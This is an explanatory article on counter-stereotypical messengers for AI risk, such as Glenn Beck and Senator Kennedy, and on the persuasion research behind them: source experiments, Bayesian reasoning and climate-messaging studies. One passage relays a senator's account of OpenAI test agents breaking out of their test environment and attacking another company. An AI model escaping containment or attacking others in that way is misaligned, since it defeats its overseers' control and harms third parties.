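# Unexpected and counter-stereotypical messengers for AI risk

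## What makes a messenger unexpected

An unexpected messenger is a person who says the opposite of what an audience would predict from their background. The usual examples are a Republican who accepts climate science and a general who wants fewer weapons. Political campaigns value such speakers highly because they believe a warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone with no apparent reason to give it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested that idea for decades. People who campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have similar hopes for conservative broadcasters, pastors and retired officers.

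One such broadcaster is Glenn Beck, who co-founded the conservative company Blaze Media. On his program he interviewed Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to build machines smarter than people. Tegmark asked for government regulation of AI companies. According to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, Beck urged his audience to sign the institute's petition and said that losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity". Blaze Media reported in *Glenn Beck* (2026) that he told a fellow host in May 2026 that nobody would ever control a superintelligent system and that any safeguard would be "a baby gate".

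Beck is an unexpected supporter of a ban on superintelligence because he belongs to a political movement that generally distrusts federal regulators. When he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, backed the ban in October 2025, many people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Republican administration, as The Star noted in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Beck's own earlier writing also pointed partly the other way. His 2012 book *Cowards* ended with a mostly cheerful chapter on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to design better AIs would improve itself far past human ability. In the chapter, which a LessWrong member posted on that forum as *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, Beck wrote that nobody can stop the explosion and that the real obstacles are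 officials and executives who cling to power. Only a sidebar cautions that machines built by any method then known would not share people's goals.

The forum's members, who thought of the subject as more or less their own, were astonished. Some joked about which account on the site was secretly Beck's, and one pointed out that Beck openly says his books are ghostwritten. A regular Beck listener would have been much less surprised by 2025, since Beck had been warning of an AI takeover for years, according to Blaze Media.

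Researchers call a speaker a counter-stereotypical messenger when the speaker's known group, interest or past views would lead the audience to expect the opposite message. An expectancy violation is the gap between what the audience expected the speaker to say and what the speaker said. Both definitions depend on the audience. Beck was a counter-stereotypical messenger for LessWrong readers in 2012, but probably not for his own listeners when he spoke on the same subject thirteen years later.

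### Surprise, belonging, expertise and interest

Beck has more than one advantage with conservative listeners, and it is easy to credit the wrong one. A messenger is surprising when the audience expected a different message from them. A messenger is in-group when the audience counts them as one of its own, whether or not the message is surprising. An expert messenger knows the subject from training or work. Expertise does not carry over from one subject to another, so an admiral who knows about war may know nothing about how an AI system learns. A person speaks against interest when they lose money, office, friends or standing by making the statement.

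John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, shows how far a politician's view of AI risk can differ from that of his party's leader. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Two days later, Kennedy tried to pass a bill that would require AI companies to build in a kill switch, a means of shutting a system down at once, because he feared that AI could become an independent species. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it.

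Whether that position was surprising for a Republican depends on which coverage one had read. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, described a party that agreed the world was not ending, and quoted Kennedy as seeing no appetite among his colleagues for regulation. A day later, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), on the left-leaning site Raw Story, relayed a report by broadcaster MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously. The table lists Kennedy beside Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator who told an audience that same week that AI could escape human control, according to Gulf News in *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*.

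| Speaker | Listener | Surprising to this listener? | One of the listener's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Republican who has heard only Trump's view | Yes | Yes |
| Kennedy | Republican who has followed the dissent in the Senate | Hardly | Yes |
| Kennedy | Democrat who has heard only Trump's view | Yes | No |
| Sanders | Democrat | No | Largely |
| Sanders | Republican | No | No |

These entries are inferences, not measurements, based on what each listener has had the chance to hear, and party is a rough guide to that at best. The Straits Times, in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, found both parties split. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, while Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would let China win the AI race.

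Kennedy's dissent may also have hurt him less than it appears. Another Republican senator, Kevin Cramer, called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". If Cramer is right, a Republican who abandons that stance seven weeks before an election could well benefit. His dissent would still surprise anyone who expected loyalty to the president, but it shouldn't be treated as a sacrifice.

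People can also disagree about whether a messenger is speaking against their own interest. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, he seemed to be asking for something that would hurt his company's sales. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that AI companies faced heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. A listener who accepts Sacks's account would think Amodei was protecting his company.

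### Whose warnings people expect

Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, are the most familiar source of warnings about AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, are mentioned most often. Safety charities, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, are nonprofits whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of the technology. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

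These groups overlap, and they have been warning about AI for some time. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed a 22-word sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Michigan Public, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, 2023). The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, describes it in *AI Safety Newsletter #65* as a forerunner of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. By 2025 the people who expect the worst had a nickname, "doomers", which Michigan Public used in the headline of its report on Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, 2025).

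A predictable speaker can still be the right person to ask. Someone who wants to know whether engineers can control a learning system has better reason to consult Bengio than Beck. But a listener can discount a familiar warning before hearing it, particularly once the speaker's group has become a political label. During the September 2026 dispute, the Defense Department posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan gives readers who agree with it a reason to ignore effective altruists, but no reason to ignore Beck.

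### Which danger does the speaker name?

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it in almost the same way. Beck has explained the idea to a general audience as the last of three stages, in a Blaze Media (2025) summary that was included in the documents of a House of Representatives hearing. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, artificial general intelligence can do any intellectual task that a person can, and superintelligence surpasses people in everything. A warning about superintelligence can make sense before any such system exists, because it concerns what companies say they intend to build.

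An AI catastrophe is mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by AI. This includes a plague designed with AI's help, a nuclear war set off by a military AI system, and AI systems that escape their makers' control. It excludes lost jobs, harm to children, faked videos and higher electricity bills. Those harms may be serious, and some have already happened, but a person can worry about all of them without believing that AI threatens human survival.

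Many apparently striking warnings about AI concern something other than catastrophe, and Beck's warnings show how the danger can vary even for one speaker. In March 2026 he warned about AI replacing workers and attacked universal basic income as a way of pacifying them, as Blaze Media reported in *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026* (2026). In a May interview he spoke of a superintelligence that nobody could control. By August his first priority was to keep China from controlling the outcome, and his second was that towns should bargain hard with the builders of data centers, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (2026). Only the May interview centers on loss of human control, so counting all three as warnings of catastrophe would overstate how often his audience hears one.

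Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raises both catastrophic risk and other harms in a single article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026). She opens with a former Anthropic researcher's fear that AI could escape human control, and with a July incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke out of their test environment and attacked another company. She then turns to sexual abuse imagery, chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, musicians' copyright and utility rates. She welcomes a bipartisan effort on catastrophic risk, but the bills she describes as her own deal largely with the other harms. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that two evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in 2025 similarly raised both uncontrollable machines and the automation of work.

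A messenger who warns about "control" may be worried about AI itself or about who will hold power through it. Bannon talked of "summoning the demon" in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, which sounds like fear of the machine. But when he asked who controls the country, he meant whether technology executives or the American people would be in charge. He was worried about concentration of power, which a perfectly obedient AI would make worse.

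A signature is even weaker evidence of what a person fears. The Future of Life Institute introduces its call for a prohibition with a list of concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio, Hinton, Bannon and Beck among the first to sign. Mike Mullen, a former national security official, also signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. His signature shows that he supports the prohibition, but not whether he fears a war, a rival power or a machine that nobody can switch off.

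Because of this difference, a legislator under pressure to act on AI can vote for a bill on a lesser concern and truthfully claim to have acted. In the week of Trump's "hoax" posts, for example, the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers that, as Raw Story pointed out, did nothing about the existential concerns.

### How to read a source experiment

A voter might become more worried after reading Blackburn's article because he did not expect it from a Republican, because he is a Republican too, or because the July break-out would have alarmed him whoever described it. Researchers can rarely separate these explanations by watching real audiences, so they run source experiments, which keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them.

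Suppose 3,000 people read a paragraph asking Congress to forbid superintelligence until scientists can control it. A computer randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of three versions, which name a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, or no one as the source. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the three groups should be alike on average in age, party and prior worry about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the source cue (the information about who is speaking) caused the difference.

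Suppose 50 percent of those who saw no name support the ban, compared with 55 percent of those who saw the Republican's. The difference is 5 percentage points, or 50 extra supporters in a group of 1,000. A press release might call this a 10 percent increase, since 5 is a tenth of 50. If the name had no effect, the difference between two groups of 1,000 would still fall within about 4.4 points in either direction in 19 out of 20 experiments, so a 5-point difference is only just distinguishable from chance. With 200 people in each group, that margin grows to almost 10 points, and a 5-point difference would be very weak evidence that the name had an effect.

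When people answer on a scale, say from 1 to 7, researchers often report an effect size instead. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the averages are 4.3 and 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If you pick one person at random from each group, an effect of 0.2 means the one who saw the senator's name will be more supportive about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the name had no effect.

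If Republicans warm to the Republican senator's warning, their answers alone cannot show whether they did so because it surprised them or because he belongs to their party. Democratic readers help to separate the two explanations. If surprise makes the warning persuasive, the Republican should persuade Democrats as well, perhaps better than their own senator does. If shared party matters instead, they should prefer the Democrat. Comparing readers of the version without a name with a group that reads nothing shows how far the argument persuades on its own. A careful experimenter also asks readers what they had expected the senator to say, since a speaker whom the researchers consider surprising may not surprise the people in the study.

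Such comparisons need very large samples. If half of each group in the example are Republicans and half Democrats, the margin of error on the difference between the two parties' reactions is nearly 9 points, twice the margin for everyone together. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a messenger works overall but too small to show for whom. Participants also typically answer a few minutes after reading one paragraph, whereas Beck's listeners have heard him for years.

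## How surprise changes what a listener infers

Listeners usually form some idea of why a speaker made a claim. The speaker may believe it, may be repeating what people in their position always say, or may gain something by saying it. Psychologists call this attribution. In the 1970s Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken used it to explain why unexpected statements persuade, and *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps.

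When a politician addresses a hall full of environmentalists, a listener expects him to praise environmental laws to win the audience's votes. If he does, the listener learns little about the laws, because the politician would have praised them whether or not they worked. If he instead says the laws are a mistake, his wish for votes can't explain it. The listener looks for a reason strong enough to outweigh that wish, and the obvious candidate is that the facts convinced the politician. The listener therefore trusts him more and thinks his message more likely to be accurate.

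Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this idea in 1966 with a speaker whom few people would trust. They gave participants a newspaper interview arguing for either stronger or weaker powers for courts and prosecutors, and attributed it to either a habitual criminal or a respected official. The criminal persuaded readers about as well as the official did when he argued for stronger powers, but when he argued for weaker ones, readers moved slightly the other way. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly cites the experiment as evidence that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain. Few readers can have identified with the criminal, so shared identity is a poor explanation of his success. But some may have found him credible because he knew crime at first hand.

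Eagly, Wendy Wood and Chaiken later distinguished two suspicions a listener may have about a speaker. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that the speaker's background gave them a one-sided view of the facts. Reporting bias is the suspicion that the speaker knows the facts but will not state them candidly. In their 1978 experiment, students read a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some students learned whether the politician's background leaned toward business or the environment, and others learned which side his audience was on. When this information led students to expect the opposite position, the speech persuaded them more and they judged the politician less biased. They also thought him less sincere when his speech matched his audience's views.

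These two suspicions apply to different people in the argument about AI. A researcher who has spent ten years among colleagues who fear AI may be sincere, but a listener can still wonder whether that researcher has heard the other side. With an executive who sells AI systems, the listener is more likely to wonder whether the executive is being candid.

### Trust or closer attention

According to Petty and colleagues, the surprising speaker in all of these early experiments also went against his own personal interest, so nobody could tell whether listeners were responding to the surprise or to the sacrifice. Petty's team separated the two by comparing a speaker who goes against his own interest with one who goes against the interest of his group.

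Their first experiment involved 66 white students at Ohio State University, none of them children of alumni. Each read the opening of a letter about who should receive a scholarship, written by Bill Johnston, a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. In one pair of versions, he recommended either himself or another finalist. In the other pair, he recommended giving the money to either minority students or the children of alumni. The students then rated his trustworthiness on a scale from -3 to +3.

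Both unexpected letters surprised the students, but only one made them trust Johnston more. They rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he recommended another finalist for the scholarship, compared with 0.83 when he recommended himself. When he went against his group by favoring the children of alumni over minority students, they rated it at 0.87, compared with 1.36 when he favored minority students, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Petty and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because a person who goes against his group can look disloyal as well as unselfish. Asked to explain Johnston's choice, 39 percent of the students who saw him give up the scholarship mentioned selflessness. Nobody who read the letters about groups mentioned selfishness or selflessness.

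A second experiment measured persuasion. In it, 288 students read an article arguing that some students should get free tuition in return for work on campus. The students who would benefit belonged either to the writer's own group or to another one. Half of the articles gave strong arguments, for example that the university could spend the savings on recruiting outstanding professors, and the rest gave weak ones, for example that it could spend them on paint and shrubbery. Readers then rated the program from 1 to 9.

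| Arguments | Writer favors his own group | Writer favors another group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5.04 | 5.94 |
| Weak | 4.83 | 4.65 |

Readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the writer took the unexpected side but hardly did so when he took the expected one, which suggests that surprise made them read more carefully. When he took the unexpected side, strong arguments gained almost a full point. Weak arguments lost only 0.18, far too little to distinguish from chance, so the experiment offers no general evidence that a surprising speaker with a weak case does worse than a predictable one.

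People who do not normally enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire, may respond less favorably to weak arguments when the writer is unexpected. In that group, the average for weak arguments fell from 5.35 to 4.45 when the writer was unexpected, while the average for strong ones rose from 5.00 to 6.07. Each weak-argument average comes from fewer than forty readers, and the drop is borderline statistically significant. People who did enjoy thinking hard distinguished weak arguments from strong ones whether or not the writer was unexpected.

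A Republican senator who warns about AI roughly resembles the student who favors another group. Petty's results suggest that people who would otherwise pay little attention will listen to him more closely but won't automatically trust him more, so what he gains will depend on how good his argument is. A chief executive who asks for limits on his own company is closer to the student who gives up the scholarship, if listeners think he would lose by it. They may trust him more and check his argument less. An earlier experiment by Joseph Priester and Petty found both effects when a speaker went against his own interest. However, Petty and colleagues never compared the two kinds of surprise in a single test of persuasion, and results from messages about a tuition program at another university may not apply to warnings about human extinction.

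Surprise can also lead a listener to an unflattering explanation. In an experiment that Kellogg Insight describes, people read about a man who opposed capital punishment and then voted for it. Some also read that he had happened to attend an event where speakers explained the moral reasons they supported it, and they thought him less of a hypocrite. A speaker who has changed sides therefore has good reason to explain how it happened.

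### How far should a warning move a listener?

The psychologists measured how listeners do react. Probability theory gives a standard for how they ought to react, and it makes clear what has to be true of an unexpected speaker before the surprise counts as evidence. The standard is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

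The likelihood ratio is the probability that this speaker would warn if the risk is real, divided by the probability that they would warn if it is not. A listener who starts out giving the risk a 20 percent chance of being real has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the rule. Nobody has measured them for any real speaker.

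| Speaker | Chance of warning if the risk is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advocate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| Unexpected speaker | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 60% |
| Unexpected speaker who may have another motive | 0.51 | 0.335 | 1.52 | 28% |
| Unexpected speaker who knows nothing about the risk | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 20% |

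The expected advocate would almost certainly warn if the risk were real and would probably warn even if it were not, so the warning barely changes the listener's belief. The unexpected speaker usually says nothing in either case, but is six times as likely to warn if the risk is real. Their warning therefore raises the listener's odds that the risk is real from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent.

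The third row adds a 30 percent chance that the speaker has a motive, such as money or publicity, that would produce the warning whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, the chance of a warning becomes 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.30) = 0.51. If it is not, the chance is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.335. The warning loses most of its value as evidence, even though the listener initially thought the speaker probably had no such motive. Hearing the warning raises the chance of such a motive from 30 to about 81 percent, because a speaker with the motive always warns and one without it rarely does. This is why an accusation like the one David Sacks made against Dario Amodei, that Amodei's call for slower development would serve his company, can do so much damage without anyone proving it.

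In the fourth row, the warning is just as surprising as a groundless warning from the second speaker, but it provides no evidence. A statement is surprising if the person rarely makes it, but it is evidence only if they make it more often when it is true. A pastor or a broadcaster with no information about AI systems could astonish an audience and still give it no reason to change its mind. If the pastor has spoken with engineers, or has read their arguments and tested them while strongly wanting to disbelieve them, the ratio rises above 1.

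A speaker can make the ratio larger by sending what economists call a costly signal, a statement that is informative because someone who did not believe it would not accept the loss that comes with making it. An engineer who resigns and gives up valuable shares to warn the public sends one if an engineer without that belief would have kept the shares. The loss raises the ratio only if it deters unbelievers more than believers. If it halved both of the unexpected speaker's probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025, the ratio would still be 6, so the warning would be rarer and more dramatic but no more informative.

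The same arithmetic makes an expected advocate's silence informative. The advocate in the first row stays silent with probability 0.05 if the risk is real and 0.20 if it is not, so a listener who notices the silence should lower their belief in the risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent. A well-known AI pessimist who announced that the danger had passed would thus be an unexpected messenger, and the announcement should lower the listener's belief considerably.

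Listeners can even have reason to move away from what they hear, as Walster's readers did when the criminal asked for weaker courts. Negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's good opinion of that candidate, which researchers often treat as a failure of reason. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) presents a model in which this can happen to rational voters who allow for bias in the source.

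How the warning reached the listener matters too. When twenty people like the unexpected speaker in the second row each decide independently whether to warn, the probability that at least one does is 0.999 if the risk is real and 0.64 if it is not. A listener who learns only that someone in this group has warned should apply a ratio of 1.56 and end up at 28 percent. If the listener also learns that the other nineteen considered the question and kept quiet, their belief should fall below where it started, since about six of the twenty would have warned if the risk were real.

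*Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations* (Groeling and Baum, 2009) found that American evening news heavily over-represented criticism of a president by members of his own party and under-represented their support. A viewer who sees a Republican criticize a Republican president on the news is therefore probably watching someone a producer sought out for that dissent.

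### Biased advisers and Nixon in China

The political scientist Randall Calvert applied this kind of reasoning to political advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). He argued that a rational decision maker can do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one, even if neutral advice is no harder to get.

Suppose a president is 80 percent confident that sending troops abroad would go well, and will send them unless his confidence drops below 50 percent. A neutral adviser opposes 75 percent of the interventions that would go badly and 25 percent of those that would go well. If she opposes this one, the president's confidence falls to 57 percent and he still sends the troops. A hawkish adviser opposes only 40 percent of the bad interventions, but just 2 percent of the good ones. If she opposes this one, his confidence falls to 17 percent and he keeps the troops home. Only the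 hawk's advice could change his decision, even though she fails to oppose most bad interventions.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's harmful consequences beforehand. But bias is useful only within limits. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) modeled a leader choosing between an adviser who shares the leader's politics and one who knows more but is more biased. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the better-informed adviser.

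Voters face a similar problem when a politician proposes something out of character. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, yet he opened relations with communist China in the early 1970s. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) asks when an unlikely party is the one that can carry out a large policy change. Its other examples are the hawkish Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace, and the Argentine president Carlos Menem, who introduced market reforms as the leader of a populist party.

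In their model, the party in office knows more than voters do about the circumstances that make a policy wise or foolish. It proposes a policy, and voters, who see the proposal but not the reasons for it, then decide whether to keep the party in power. The party may have proposed a new policy because circumstances changed, in which case most voters would want it too, or because factions inside the party pushed for it.

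A simplified version shows how voters can use a party's reputation to distinguish the influence of circumstances from that of party factions. Policies lie on a scale from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. The left-wing party usually stands at 3, the right-wing party at 7 and the typical voter at 5. If the party in office proposes 8, and circumstances and party factions vary about equally, voters should attribute half the distance between 8 and the party's usual position to circumstances.

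- From the right-wing party, a proposal of 8 is 1 point out of character. Voters credit circumstances with 0.5, so the typical voter now wants 5.5 and finds the proposal much too extreme.
- From the left-wing party, the same proposal is 5 points out of character. Voters credit circumstances with 2.5, so the typical voter now wants 7.5 and finds the proposal close to ideal.

In the full model, a party can also anticipate how voters will interpret its proposal. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, but that left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing policies. The reverse holds for left-wing policies. They expect such reversals mainly when the change is large and rare, needs majority support, and has results too far off for voters to wait for them. They do not claim that every big reform needs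 an unlikely leader. Margaret Thatcher, for example, privatized British industry as a committed supporter of free markets.

A ban on superintelligence would meet those conditions rather well, because it would be a drastic change, it would need public support, and voters cannot safely wait for the outcome before judging it. But the model also assumes that the politician has private information. It would therefore apply to a president who turned against AI development after months of classified briefings, but not to a senator who has read the same newspapers as everyone else, unless voters think he knows more than he does.

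The disagreement must also be one that information could settle. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. Whether engineers can keep control of a superintelligent system is largely a question of information. A surprising convert has much less evidence to offer on whether people should want machines to do their work for them, because that is largely a question of values.

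### Surprise against shared identity

All of these accounts imply that an unexpected statement should affect anyone who found it unexpected and can see why it is informative. Shared identity should help a speaker only with the speaker's own group, so the reactions of people outside that group help distinguish the two explanations.

Berinsky (2015) came closest to running this test in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, using a false rumor that President Obama's health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010, he divided 1,701 people (a figure from EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*) into five groups. One group read nothing, another read only the rumor, and a third read the rumor and a correction that quoted the American Medical Association and an organization for retired people. The last two groups read the rumor and the same correction with a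 politician added, the Republican senator John Isakson for one group and the Democratic representative Earl Blumenauer for the other.

Of those who read nothing, 50 percent rejected the rumor, compared with 58 percent of those who read the correction with the Republican. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the three corrections did about equally well in the full sample, so the result is no evidence that the Republican's name mattered, and the facts alone could explain it.

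The Republican did better among the 876 people who had passed two checks for careful reading. He was the most effective source in this group, and he had the largest effect on Democrats as well as on Republicans. Surprise would predict this pattern, but shared identity would not. The evidence is weak, because his lead over the Democratic source was still small enough to be chance, and the groups became even smaller when Berinsky divided them by party. Berinsky found a clearer difference when he asked the careful readers whether they supported the health care law itself. Support was lowest among those who had read the Democrat's correction, and significantly lower than among those who had read the Republican's.

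The two politicians' statements also differed in wording, not just in the speaker's party, because Berinsky used real quotations. Both men had helped draft the provisions that gave rise to the rumor, so Isakson was defending his own work when he contradicted his party. Readers who noticed this had a reason to discount him, so his name may have had less effect than that of a Republican with no stake in the provisions.

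About a week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again. The Republican correction was still the most effective, but the share rejecting the rumor among those who read it had fallen by about 10 points, and the differences among the five groups were no longer statistically significant. In a later policy brief, Berinsky wrote that citizens across the political spectrum see Republicans who speak out against the rumor as credible. His data suggest this, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

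Baum and Groeling (2008), in *Shot by the Messenger*, studied the same question in wartime. They showed participants edited news reports in which Republican or Democratic members of Congress praised or criticized President George W. Bush on national security. The reports were labeled as coming from either CNN or the more conservative Fox News. A Republican who criticizes a Republican president harms his own party, and so does a Democrat who praises one. A Democrat who criticizes a Republican president does not harm his own party, so his criticism is what economists call cheap talk.

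Baum and Groeling found that statements against the interests of the speaker's own party moved opinion more than statements that served them. They also found that some messages could be more credible on a television channel that viewers considered politically hostile than on a friendly one. Praise for a Republican president, for example, is more surprising on a channel that people think is against him. The channel result is the most useful one for separating surprise from identity, because viewers who trust a report more when it comes from the other side cannot be responding to shared identity.

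They also found some evidence that viewers trust channels on their own side, although parts of that analysis were only marginally significant. The two effects can operate together, and both should strengthen a Republican's criticism of a Republican president on Fox when the viewer is a Republican.

The experiment has weaknesses that make the size of its effect hard to judge. The participants were students, and every group saw a report, so there was no baseline. Democratic praise of Bush was so scarce that Baum and Groeling had to take some Democrats' remarks out of context and attribute a Republican senator's praise to a little-known Democrat. They looked for the same pattern in a national survey about the Iraq War, but the respondents had chosen which channel to watch. Later researchers have tested the Nixon argument more directly by comparing hawkish and dovish leaders who make the same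 proposal.

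## What climate experiments found about Republican and military speakers

Climate change is a convenient subject for testing unexpected messengers because most Americans know what each party usually says about it. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites research in which 83 percent of Democrats but only 22 percent of Republicans wanted the president and Congress to treat global warming as a high priority. A Republican who calls for action therefore surprises nearly everyone, but he also belongs to the party that campaigners most want to persuade. If a Republican reader changes his mind, the reason may be the surprise or the shared party.

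### Republicans who accept the science

*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) tested whether corrections of false claims about climate science work better when they come from Republicans, Democrats or scientists. Republicans were the most persuasive, whatever the reader's party, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

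In an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggested three reasons: few Republicans take this position, it attracts attention because it rejects the party line, and it can cost a politician his seat, as when Representative Bob Inglis lost his primary in 2010. If attention is what matters, the speaker still needs a good argument, as the writer in Petty's tuition experiment did.

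For *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (2019), Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland recruited 1,850 people in July 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read a short appeal for action on climate change. One appeal described flooded coasts, droughts and wildfires as a threat to the environment. The other described migration and conflicts over land and water as a threat to national security. Each appeal had five versions, attributed to Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, military leaders, climate scientists or just "some groups". About 185 people read each of the ten versions.

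The table gives the average answers of Republicans who read the environmental appeal, calculated from the published regression results. The first column of answers uses a scale from 1 to 5 and the others use scales from 1 to 7.

| Source | Climate threatens the environment | Support for clean-energy laws | Scientists agree on human causes | Human-caused climate change is a hoax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
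| "Some groups" | 3.08 | 4.76 | 4.82 | 3.52 |
| Republican leaders | 3.58 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 3.36 |
| Democratic leaders | 2.98 | 4.83 | 4.86 | 4.12 |
| Military leaders | 3.25 | 4.92 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Climate scientists | 3.13 | 4.87 | 5.36 | 3.95 |

Messages from Republican leaders raised Republican voters' sense of threat from climate change by half a point, or roughly 0.37 standard deviations. But only about 55 Republicans read each version, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a full point. Climate scientists were almost as effective as Republican leaders at convincing Republicans that scientists agree about climate change, which suggests that Republicans don't simply ignore climate scientists.

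Bolsen and colleagues also used a lenient test. They flagged a result, in either direction, if chance would produce one that large in the same direction less than 10 percent of the time. About one comparison in five would therefore be flagged by chance alone. Among Republican readers, they flagged 14 of 56 comparisons, when about 11 would be expected by chance. Republican leaders stand out among the speakers. Five of their 14 comparisons were flagged, all in favor of the climate message, when chance would produce one or two in that direction. But the questions overlap heavily, so these are not five separate confirmations.

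The largest effect in the experiment was on Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research. On a 7-point scale, their average fell from 4.82 when the national security appeal came from "some groups" to 3.86 when it came from Republican leaders. This drop is less impressive given that military leaders and even Democratic leaders also lowered the average by half a point or more, and that Republicans who read the environmental appeal from "some groups" averaged only 4.24. It seems that the anonymous security appeal made Republicans unusually suspicious, and that naming almost anyone as the source helped.

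Democratic readers could in principle show whether surprise made a message more persuasive, but most of them already strongly supported clean-energy laws. They scored about 6.4 out of 7 before any source was named, so their support could not rise much. Their average on whether climate change threatens national security was about 3.3 out of 5, which left more room for an increase. Republican leaders did not clearly change that average with either the security or the environmental appeal. Military leaders raised it by 0.28 with the security appeal and by 0.57 with the environmental one. If surprise alone were persuasive, Republican leaders should have raised it too. The groups are again small enough that Republican leaders may have had a modest effect that Bolsen and colleagues could not detect.

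### Soldiers and generals

Military leaders persuaded people mainly about military matters. In the full sample, they increased the belief that climate change threatens national security, whichever appeal they made. When they made the security appeal, they did not change people's support for renewable-energy laws or their belief that the climate is changing. People may reasonably trust a general about security without treating him as an authority on climate science.

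Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change*, studied an ordinary soldier as a messenger instead of a senior officer. They reasoned that conservatives trust service members and that readers would not expect a soldier to worry about the climate. They also thought he would seem less politically ambitious than a senior officer, because both parties now use retired generals as spokesmen. His concern would have been realistic, since in a survey of service members, nearly two thirds expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three quarters expected it to damage American bases.

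In May 2019, 1,702 American adults read one of five short articles. Four were invented opinion pieces about either the environment or national security, each attributed to either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years' service writing in *The Military Times*. The fifth was about the history of baseball. Readers had to spend at least 20 seconds on the page before they could answer questions.

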